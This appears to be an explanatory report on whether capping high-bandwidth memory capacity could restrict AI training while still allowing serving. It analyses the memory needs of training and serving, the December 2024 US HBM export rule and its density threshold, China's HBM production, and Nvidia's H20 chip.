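# Limits on high-bandwidth memory as a way to restrict AI training but allow serving

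## What training and serving each keep in memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several chips stacked on top of one another. The stack sits right beside a processor, so data can move between the two very fast. Most leading AI accelerators use HBM. An accelerator is a processor designed for AI arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), and comes in one package with its memory.

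Companies use accelerators mainly for training and serving. Training computes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, from a large body of data. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model to answer people's requests.

AI depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and very few firms make it, so it is a natural target for governments that want some control over AI. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024, under a rule that limits bandwidth per unit of area, not the amount of memory. A capacity cap would instead limit how many gigabytes of fast memory a chip may carry. It is meant to stop or slow the training of large models while still letting people use existing ones. Whether it would do so depends on what training and serving each keep in memory and how often the processor has to read it.

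### Capacity, bandwidth and supply

An accelerator's memory capacity is how many bytes its memory holds, usually given in gigabytes (GB, billions of bytes). Its memory bandwidth is how many bytes a second the processor can read from or write to that memory, usually given in terabytes (TB, thousands of GB) a second. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) lists 80 GB and 3.35 TB a second for Nvidia's H100, and 192 GB and 8 TB a second for the newer B200. Either chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), in the online magazine AI Frontiers, compares HBM to both the stockroom and the conveyor belt of a factory, with capacity as the size of the stockroom and bandwidth as the speed of the belt.

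HBM is fast because so many wires connect it to the processor. One stack of a recent generation has more than a thousand, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many, so the stack and the processor sit together on a special base layer, and the stack has to touch one of the processor's edges. Inside the stack, vertical connections run through the silicon from one memory chip to the next. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), a paper from Google, compares one stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, with one module of DDR5, the usual server memory. The HBM4 stack holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB a second, while the DDR5 module holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB a second. Some HBM4 is faster, and Micron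 gives more than 2.8 TB a second for its own.

HBM is hard to manufacture. The vertical connections take up room on every chip, and Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix fits 0.16 gigabits into a square millimetre of HBM3, but 0.296 into the same area of its comparable DDR4. Stacking also makes defects more likely. If 99% of the joints between layers succeed, only about nine in ten twelve-layer stacks have no failed joints. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that HBM uses three to four times as many silicon wafers per bit as DDR5.

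Only three companies produce HBM at a globally competitive scale, in a handful of facilities concentrated in East Asia, according to *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), a primer from the research organisation RAND. They are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. AI Frontiers puts their joint share of HBM wafers at 97%, and the cost of HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip. Demand has outpaced their output. SK Hynix reportedly sold its entire 2026 output in advance, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, and the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that shortages of HBM and its packaging have repeatedly held back accelerator production. If HBM limits the number of accelerators, a capacity cap that halves the memory on each chip but doesn't restrict the number of chips could let makers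 equip more of them.

### What training holds

A large language model is a long chain of matrix multiplications arranged in layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the accelerator runs a batch of text through all the layers and the model predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the accelerator works back from the errors to compute a gradient for every weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A procedure called the optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights, and the next step begins.

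During a training step, memory holds the weights, the gradients, the optimizer state and the activations. The optimizer state is a set of running averages, kept for every weight, that reduce the effect of noise in individual gradients. The activations are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses.

The first three grow with the number of weights, and engineers' rule of thumb is that together they take 16 bytes per weight. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on training with less memory, gives the calculation. It assumes Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, and mixed precision, in which the chip does the heavy arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and the optimizer works on 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each).

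| What training keeps for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits, for the forward and backward passes | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A full-precision copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Training keeps the full-precision copy because a single update is usually tiny compared with the weight, and rounding would often erase it in a 16-bit number. The last three rows together make up the 12 bytes of optimizer state. Some optimizers keep coarser averages, which brings the total below 16 bytes, but training may then converge less well.

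Rajbhandari and colleagues applied the rule of 16 bytes per weight to GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. The weights take 3 GB in 16-bit form, but the model could not be trained on a GPU with 32 GB. Training needs 24 GB under the rule, plus about 60 GB for the activations from a batch of 32 passages of roughly a thousand tokens each.

A larger example is Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. The model is old but thoroughly documented. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 80 layers, a width of 8,192 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Counting the matrix entries from these figures gives about 70.6 billion weights. The weights take 141 GB at 2 bytes each. The training state takes 16 bytes per weight, or 1.13 TB, which is eight times as much, not counting activations.

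Activations follow a different rule, because they grow with the amount of text in the batch. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, a paper from Nvidia, derived a formula for the standard design of the time. For *b* passages of *s* tokens, in a network of width *h* with *a* attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another), each layer leaves behind

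s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h) bytes.

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, 96 layers, 96 heads and a width of 12,288. Training it on a single passage of 2,048 tokens requires storing about 2.9 GB of activations per layer, or about 275 GB in total, which is about four-fifths of the 350 GB that the weights occupy.

Engineers rarely keep all of this. They usually use recomputation, also known as activation checkpointing, in which the chip stores only the input to each layer and recalculates the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. In the GPT-3 example, this cuts 275 GB to about 5 GB. It requires an extra forward pass, and Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 30 to 40% increase in running time.

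"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" reports that over two thirds of GPT-3's activations come from one part of the attention calculation that takes very little arithmetic. Recomputing only that part saves 70% of the activation memory and adds 2.7% more operations. Combined with a better way of splitting activations among eight chips, the method cut activation memory to below 20% of what the same chips had held before, compared with 10% for full recomputation. On one layer of a 22-billion-weight model, the extra time fell from 39% with full recomputation to 4%, and on models of 530 billion and one trillion weights it was 2%. A team that is short of memory can therefore shrink its activations a great deal while adding only a few per cent to its training time.

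### What serving holds

Serving needs no gradients or optimizer state, and without a backward pass it can drop each activation as soon as the next layer has used it. The large items it keeps in memory are the weights and the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens because the model uses them to process each new token.

To choose the next token, a model relates the newest token to all the earlier ones in every layer. Each layer computes three short lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with each earlier token's key to set that token's weight, then blends the earlier values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the chip computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. The first phase of serving is prefill, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once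 and fills the cache. The second is decode, when it generates the answer one token at a time, rereading the cache for each.

The size of the cache in bytes, for one conversation, is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens,

where the 2 stands for a key and a value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each, and 128 numbers per head, at 2 bytes each. That makes 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 MB, for every token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, the length of a fair-sized book, takes 42 GB (43 GB if one counts 128K as 131,072).

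Model designers have found several ways to reduce this number. In Llama 3, 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that the same conversation would take about 336 GB without this sharing. DeepSeek-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores the keys and values in a compressed form that takes 69,120 bytes a token by Singh's count, about a fifth of Llama's figure. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on a later model, describes sharing part of the cache between layers and storing its main part in 4-bit numbers. These methods reduce the memory per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the conversation.

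To serve one user with one long conversation, Llama 3 70B needs 141 GB for weights and 42 GB for cache, about 183 GB in total. That fits on a single B200 with a little room to spare, whereas the training state of the same model would fill six.

### Why bandwidth limits the speed of an answer

Capacity decides whether a model fits. How fast it writes depends mostly on bandwidth, because the processor has to read all the weights and the user's whole KV cache for each new token. That gives a ceiling on the speed of decode for one user:

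tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache).

When Llama 3 70B runs on a B200 with a 128,000-token conversation, it reads 183 GB from memory for each token. At 8 TB a second, that takes at least 23 milliseconds, which limits the user to 44 tokens a second. Singh arrives at the same figure. This is a calculated limit, and a real system would be slower. With a very short conversation, the limit rises only to about 57 tokens a second, because most of the data read is weights.

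*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) adds a second limit, the time the calculations take, so the time per token is at least the larger of the reading time and the calculating time. The calculating time hardly matters for a single user, because each 2-byte weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte read. An H100 could do about 295 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, so its processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

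Training, by contrast, applies the same weights to thousands of tokens at once, because the text already exists and no token has to wait for the one before it. For passages of 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the training of its largest Llama 3 model, each byte of weights read from memory is used in roughly 8,000 operations, so the processor's arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as similar to training and often limited by computing power, and decode as limited by memory. A chip with plenty of computing power and slow memory would therefore be poor for answering questions but might be tolerable for training.

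Patel and colleagues stress that a limit on bandwidth now slows part of training too. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and training reinforces the good ones. The model produces these attempts through decode, so the limit matters more as a developer devotes more of its computing to reinforcement learning.

Serving companies can ease the bandwidth problem by batching, which means answering several users together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to compute one new token for each user, so the users share the memory traffic for the weights. The chip must still read a separate KV cache for each user, because each has a different conversation. For a batch of *b* users, the memory traffic per token generated is the size of the weights divided by *b*, plus the size of one KV cache.

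| Users in the batch | GB read per token, conversations of 8,000 tokens | GB read per token, conversations of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 183 |
| 8 | 20 | 60 |
| 32 | 7.0 | 46 |
| 128 | 3.7 | 43 |

Serving 128 users in a batch instead of one cuts memory traffic per token nearly fortyfold for short conversations, but only about fourfold for long ones, and a batch of eight achieves most of that fourfold reduction. Traffic per token in the long conversations cannot fall below 42 GB, the size of each user's cache, however large the batch. Singh calculates that reading caches generates more traffic than reading weights once conversations exceed 427,000 tokens for a single user, 13,400 for a batch of 32, or 1,700 for a batch of 256. Batching also needs capacity, since all the caches have to be in memory together. Twenty-four conversations of 128,000 tokens, plus the weights, take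 up slightly more memory than the 1.13 TB of training state.

### The models of 2026

Llama 3 70B uses all of its weights for every token, but most large models of 2026 are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Memory still has to hold every expert.

The first model listed in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* is the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives the same total for its predecessor, Kimi K3, which would be the largest known open-weight model once Moonshot AI released the weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, according to SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*. The smaller DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion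 weights in its main network, with 8 billion active in prefill and 16 billion in decode, and another 196 billion in a separate memory component. The table uses the same 2 and 16 bytes per weight for every model so that they can be compared, but the developers may well use other formats.

| Model | Total weights | Active per token in decode | Weights at 2 bytes | Training state at 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
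| Llama 3 70B | 70.6 billion | all | 0.14 TB | 1.13 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (main network) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 1.1 TB | 8.8 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.2 TB | 25.6 TB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 44.8 TB |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is about eight times the size of Llama 3 70B, yet for one user it reads only about 32 GB of weights per token, compared with Llama's 141 GB. The larger model still needs more memory capacity, because all its weights must be stored. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need thirty B200s to hold its weights at 2 bytes each, before storing any user's conversation. Ma and Patterson observe that mixtures of experts let models grow a lot for a modest increase in training cost, but that serving them takes more memory and more communication between chips, which is a problem for a rule meant to spare serving.

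### The case for a capacity cap

There is a reasonable argument for capping memory capacity, because training needs much more memory than serving. Training needs 16 bytes per weight and serving needs 2, so the state of a model in training is eight times as large as the finished model, and activations add to that. If a regulator reduced the memory of every chip, training should run out of room long before serving does. A single B200 can serve Llama 3 70B to one person but has far too little memory to train it by the ordinary method. A finished model often still works well with its weights rounded to 1 byte each, which raises the ratio to sixteen to one.

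A rule could also, in principle, allow plenty of flash memory and cap only the memory that a chip can rewrite at will. A finished model's weights never change, whereas training rewrites every weight, and the two running averages kept for each weight, at every step. Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash in the manner of HBM, which would give about 512 GB per stack at the reading speed of HBM4. Flash wears out if a chip writes to it often, so they recommend it for data that seldom changes, such as a finished model's weights. Serving would still need ordinary HBM for its KV caches, but not for the weights.

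Both versions assume that the training state must be kept on one chip and that it must be in fast memory.

The one-chip assumption fails for any developer with a cluster, because developers routinely shard a model or its training state, which means splitting it across many chips. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed how to divide all 16 bytes per weight among a cluster's chips. This cut the memory needed for a model of 7.5 billion weights from 120 GB on each chip to 1.9 GB on each of 64 chips, with 50% more communication. Meta sharded training of its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model over as many as 16,000 H100s, where the training state would fill about half a per cent of the combined memory. Developers buy that many chips for their computing power. For example, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated in 2019 that a trillion-weight model would fit on about a thousand of the GPUs of the day but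 could take more than a year to train there. A cap would restrict a person with one chip, or a laboratory with eight, much more than the companies that train the largest models.

Companies that serve models can also shard them across chips, and must do so for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they benefit less from it than companies that train models. Decode sends many small messages between chips while a user waits, so every network delay matters, as Ma and Patterson point out. Training sends large messages, and no user is waiting for the output. A memory cap that forced both onto more chips could easily hinder serving more than training.

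The assumption that training state must stay in fast memory is weaker than it looks, because much of that state is idle most of the time. The optimizer state, which takes up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, is used only at the end of a step. Offloading keeps such data in the host computer's ordinary memory or on disk and moves it to the chip when needed. Rajbhandari and colleagues could already offload activations this way for very large models. Offloading slows training because the connection to the host carries only about 64 GB a second, one fiftieth of the H100's memory bandwidth.

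Serving can also offload data, and often does so with the caches of idle conversations. But offloading the data needed for the next token is impractical. If Llama 3 70B had to fetch its weights and the cache of one long conversation, 183 GB in total, from the host at 64 GB a second, the user would wait nearly three seconds for each token.

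## The December 2024 US export rule on high-bandwidth memory

The US restricted HBM exports to China through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024. It added a paragraph on HBM, 3A090.c, to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that may need a licence to export. Paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b are for advanced AI chips.

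### The threshold

Paragraph 3A090.c covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density greater than 2 GB a second per square millimetre. Memory bandwidth density is the bandwidth of a stack, or of the package that contains it, divided by its area. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold. Ordinary memory falls far below it. A DDR5 server module that delivers 51 GB a second would have to fit into about 25 square millimetres to exceed the threshold. The paragraph also covers fast stacked memory that does not follow the industry's official HBM standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the licence requirement by designing a non-standard stack.

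BIS limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth per stack because a chip designer could get around a per-stack limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. If the limit were 1,000 GB a second per stack, for example, a manufacturer could replace one stack of 120 square millimetres and 1,200 GB a second with two stacks of 60 square millimetres and 600 GB a second each. Both would pass, and the accelerator would have the same total bandwidth. A density limit prevents this because the large stack and the two small ones all have a density of 10 GB a second per square millimetre.

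Modern stacks are far above the threshold of 2 GB a second per square millimetre. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives the standard specifications for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Each stack has 1,024 data connections carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second each, or about 1,228 GB a second in total. It holds 24 GB with eight layers of memory chips or 36 GB with twelve. A stack is roughly 11 mm long and 11 mm wide, or about 121 square millimetres, so its density is about 10 GB a second per square millimetre. A small error in the area would not change the result, because a stack this fast would have to be about 25 mm on each side to come down to the threshold.

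| Stack | Capacity | Bandwidth | Area | Density (GB a second per mm²) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, eight layers | 24 GB | 1,228 GB a second | 121 mm² | 10.1 | Yes |
| HBM3E, twelve layers | 36 GB | 1,228 GB a second | 121 mm² | 10.1 | Yes |
| Hypothetical slow stack | 36 GB | 240 GB a second | 121 mm² | 1.98 | No |

The formula does not include capacity. The two HBM3E stacks have the same speed and area, so 3A090.c treats them alike, although one holds 50% more than the other. A capacity cap would distinguish between them. An accelerator with eight stacks would have 192 GB of memory with the smaller stacks and 288 GB with the larger ones. The training state for Llama 3 70B, which is 1.13 TB without activations, would fill six accelerators with the smaller stacks or four with the larger ones.

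The third stack in the table is hypothetical, but 3A090.c would let a company sell it to China without a licence. Eight of them would give an accelerator 288 GB of memory and about 1.9 TB/s of bandwidth. Running Llama 3 70B with a conversation of 128,000 tokens, that accelerator would read 183 GB for each token it generated, so it could generate at most ten or eleven tokens a second, compared with 44 on a B200. Training would slow down too, but less, because it depends less on bandwidth. The threshold therefore allows large, slow memory, whereas a policy meant to stop training but allow serving would allow small, fast memory.

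Capacity does matter in the part of the rule that changes which Chinese factories count as making "advanced-node" chips. US rules restrict the equipment that companies may send to these factories. BIS used to define advanced memory chips by the width of their smallest features, which missed HBM. The new definition includes any DRAM that stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. DRAM is ordinary working memory, and manufacturers stack layers of it to make HBM. For a stack, BIS divides the total capacity by the stack's footprint. A single layer of SK Hynix's HBM3 stores only 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, but eight layers together store 1.28. This test identifies factories that can make advanced memory, and it does not limit how many gigabytes an accelerator may carry.

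### Stacks sold on their own

3A090.c covers HBM stacks sold on their own. It does not cover packages that combine HBM with a processor if processing is the package's main function. A stack attached to a small chip that only manages the stack's connections still counts as HBM, so a seller cannot avoid the control by adding such a chip.

Finished accelerators come under 3A090.a and 3A090.b instead. These paragraphs limit total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do per second weighted by the length of the numbers, and TPP per unit of processor area. Neither limit includes memory. BIS argued that the existing controls on finished chips were enough to cover any HBM inside them. Under the December 2024 rule, a Chinese company could therefore buy an accelerator below the processing limits, such as the Nvidia H20, with any amount of HBM already attached, but could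 not easily buy the same stacks to use with its own processor.

The rule requires a licence to export HBM to Macau and to a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. It also requires one for sales elsewhere if the exporter knows the stacks are for a company headquartered in one of those places. To cover SK Hynix and Samsung, BIS extended the rule to HBM that foreign companies make with certain US technology, software or tools. BIS presumes approval of a licence when the buyer in China belongs to a company based elsewhere, and denial for other buyers.

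The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lists the conditions under which an exporter can ship HBM without a licence. The exception is meant for US and allied companies that have their chips packaged in China. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country and cannot have a Chinese parent. The memory stacks must have a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB a second per square millimetre. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, and the exporter must ship them straight to the packaging site, with no distributor in between. The site cannot be part of a factory that makes advanced-node chips.

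If a US or allied company owns the packaging site, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent the finished products to the designer. Any other owner must send the finished products back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the difference before sending the products on to the designer or shipping more stacks to that designer or site. The exporter must report to BIS only if it cannot resolve the difference, and must do so within 60 days of finding it. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

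A stack of 121 square millimetres qualifies for this exception only if its bandwidth is below about 400 GB a second, a third of HBM3E's, so in practice the exception covers older generations. Some early coverage mixed up the two thresholds. For example, The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gave 3.3 GB a second per square millimetre as the limit for all HBM going to China, but that limit applies only to this exception.

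### Training and serving under the rule

The rule mainly aimed to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips. BIS noted that Chinese designs relied on imported HBM, and that a fast processor cannot reach its full performance without fast and plentiful memory. BIS mentioned training separately, when explaining why HBM does not qualify for two other licence exceptions that some finished chips can use. It was concerned that buyers could divert HBM stacks into products for "advanced AI model training applications".

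Other parts of the document are about both training and serving, though that phrase might suggest that BIS wanted to restrict training in particular. BIS calls HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale", and several of the dangers it lists come from running finished models: reviewing large volumes of battlefield information, supporting cyberattacks and recognising faces for surveillance. BIS did not aim to protect serving in China, so the rule's effects on serving are not a failure by its own standards. They are still useful evidence for anyone considering a memory limit meant to restrict training but allow serving.

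No part of the rule depends on what a buyer will compute. The density threshold depends on the stack, and the exclusion for packaged products depends on what the stack is attached to. The licence exception depends on the companies involved, the route, the count and the processing power of the finished chip. BIS comes closest to judging use in a temporary general licence, valid to the end of 2026, which lets some exporters supply HBM for goods that pose no concern for advanced AI, such as consumer electronics. That licence depends on the kind of product, and accelerators for training and serving are the same product.

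The rule could still affect training and serving differently by making HBM scarce. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker has 800 stacks, each with a bandwidth of 1 TB a second. It can put eight on each of 100 processors or four on each of 200. Total memory capacity and bandwidth are the same either way, but the second arrangement has twice the arithmetic power. Decode for long conversations would run no faster. Training could speed up considerably, though by less than a factor of two because the chips would have to communicate more. A shortage of HBM therefore limits serving more than training if processors are easier to get than stacks. This argument is weaker in practice because processors are also in short supply in China, and a developer with too few accelerators can still choose to use them for training instead of serving.

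### Stockpiles and Chinese HBM

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM stacks because they expected US restrictions. BIS then gave exporters until 31 December 2024 to comply with the rule, four weeks after it took effect. A chipmaker can use stored stacks long after buying them, so Chinese accelerator output in 2025 and 2026 is a poor measure of how well the rule works. Chinese buyers have also reportedly obtained restricted stacks inside packaged products.

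As of late November 2026, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The closest seems to be CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker. Its HBM3E is reportedly in risk production, an early run before a manufacturer has fully proved the process. CXMT lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced equipment for printing small features on chips, and US controls also make other equipment hard to buy. A lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the company made a net profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

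CXMT's early output is of low quality. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports that 20% to 30% of units meet the specification. CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), citing Reuters, puts SK Hynix's yield at about 70%. CXMT therefore has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units as SK Hynix for each good one. One of Reuters' sources said that the memory performs more like SK Hynix's HBM3, which is a generation older. These figures come from unnamed people, and CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention an HBM project.

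CXMT has nevertheless sent HBM samples to Chinese chip designers, and in October 2026 it reportedly planned to begin limited production within two months. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon are testing the memory, and Tom's Hardware reports they could use it in commercial products in 2027. Huawei already ships accelerators with HBM it designed itself but does not say who manufactures it.

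The shortage has made Chinese accelerators more expensive. CNews reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised prices for current and previous generations by 20% to 50% in September 2026. The higher prices apply whether the buyer wants to train a model or serve one. If CXMT or Huawei's supplier reaches volume production, imports will matter less, and the US limit will have less influence over the capacity and speed of the memory in Chinese accelerators.

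### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another major rule on AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals mainly with data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows the centre provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800.

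The new requirement does not apply to HBM sold on its own. It covers everything in 3A090 except 3A090.c, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS's own summary mentions no change to the HBM control, so the December 2024 density threshold appears to remain in force.

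HBM plays a small part in a related rule of January 2025. Factories that make or package advanced processors must presume that the processors are restricted AI chips unless there is evidence to the contrary. The law firm ArentFox Schiff says one way to overcome the presumption is to show that the package contains no HBM and has fewer than 35 billion transistors, for exports completed in 2027, or 40 billion, for exports from 2029. Here BIS treats HBM of any capacity as a sign that a chip may be an AI accelerator. The November rule tightened the January rule, leaving some chip designers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

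The November rule also distinguishes between uses, which the HBM control does not. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the data centre's customers run, which can't be determined from a chip's memory, so exporters and data centres have to investigate those customers. BIS made no such distinction for advanced AI models, and its stated concern is computing power that companies could use for "training or running" them.

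## Nvidia's H20: much memory and little computing power

Nvidia's H20 is close to the opposite of the chip that a capacity cap would produce. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market under US limits on computing power that did not cover memory. It has about 15% of the H100's computing power but larger and faster memory, so it is slow at training and good at serving.

### How the 2023 limits led to the H20

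The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The limits covered computing power and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with a slower interconnect. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reports that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government ordered Nvidia to stop exporting it in October 2023.

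The October 2023 rules replaced the interconnect limit with limits on TPP and on TPP per unit of processor area. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence, and so do most chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. Chips below 2,400, such as the H20 at 2,368, need one only if their TPP per unit of area is high enough.

SemiAnalysis reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (November 2023) that Nvidia had samples of the H20 within weeks. It found that the H20 and two smaller chips fell just within the limits on both performance and density. Neither limit counted memory, so Nvidia could add as much as it liked to make up for the reduced computing power.

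### The three chips compared

The H100 and H200 specifications come from Nvidia's H100 datasheet and H200 product page. Nvidia does not seem to publish a datasheet for the H20. When a customer asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, the reply suggested contacting the sales team. The H20 figures below therefore come from the trade press, mainly Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. IFP gives the same figure for computing power.

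| Chip | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | TPP | GB of memory per 1,000 units of TPP | 16-bit operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 15,832 | 5.1 | 295 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,368 | 40.5 | 37 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 15,832 | 8.9 | 206 |

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100 and H200, but they reach that speed only when they can skip many zeros. Otherwise they run at half that speed, which gives a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

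The H20 has eight times as much memory per unit of computing power as the H100. The last column of the table shows how many operations each chip can do in the time its memory delivers one byte. Decode for a single user needs only about one operation per byte, so even the H20's slower processor is mostly idle. In training, however, the processor limits the H20's speed.

### How well the H20 serves

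Suppose each chip serves a model of 70 billion weights, stored at 1 byte each. Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by 70 GB gives its maximum decode speed for one user with a short conversation. The table also shows how much memory is left for KV caches and the shortest time each chip could take to process an 8,000-token prompt if its processor ran at full rated speed.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
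| Maximum decode speed for one user | 48 tokens a second | 57 tokens a second | 69 tokens a second |
| Memory left for KV caches | 10 GB | 26 GB | 71 GB |
| Minimum prefill time, 8,000-token prompt | 0.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

The H20's decode ceiling is 19% higher than the H100's because its memory is 19% faster. This is close to SemiAnalysis' claim that the H20 serves language models over 20% faster. Somala's *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 guest post on the China policy newsletter ChinaTalk, also gives the H20 20% more tokens per second at its peak, and 25% less delay between tokens when the batch is small. IFP repeats the 20% figure, citing SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis published before the H20 went into mass production, so its number is probably also a calculation, and these sources should not count as independent measurements.

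The H20's extra memory capacity can matter more than its extra memory bandwidth. Llama 3 70B's KV cache takes 0.33 MB per token, so an 8,000-token conversation needs 2.6 GB. Alongside the model's weights, one H100 has room for three such conversations and one H20 has room for nine. Both chips can read their full memory contents about 43 times a second, and each read produces one token per conversation, so the H20 could generate up to about 385 tokens a second in total and the H100 about 130. The difference is this large only because the model barely fits on an H100. If the model were spread over eight chips of either kind, the H20s would have only about 22% more room for caches.

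Nvidia's preliminary tests of the H200, which matches the H100 in computing power, show the same effect. Llama 2 70B ran 1.9 times as fast on one H200 as on one H100, although the H200 has only 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. The H200 served a batch of 32 and the H100 a batch of 8. A capacity cap would remove this serving gain, which comes entirely from memory.

The H20 is much slower than the H100 at prefill, which depends on computing power. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the user would wait at least 3.8 seconds for the first word, compared with 0.6 seconds on an H100. The H20 then generates each token about 3.5 milliseconds faster, so it finishes first only if the output is longer than about 900 tokens. It is therefore better suited to reasoning models, which generate thousands of tokens before they answer, than to short summaries of long documents.

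A small benchmark on the website BestHub weakly supports the calculation above. It ran Llama 2 13B on single chips with batches of 16 and three combinations of prompt and answer length. On average the H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100, with slower prefill and faster decode. The support is weak because the model is small and old and it is unclear who ran the test.

### Training on H20s

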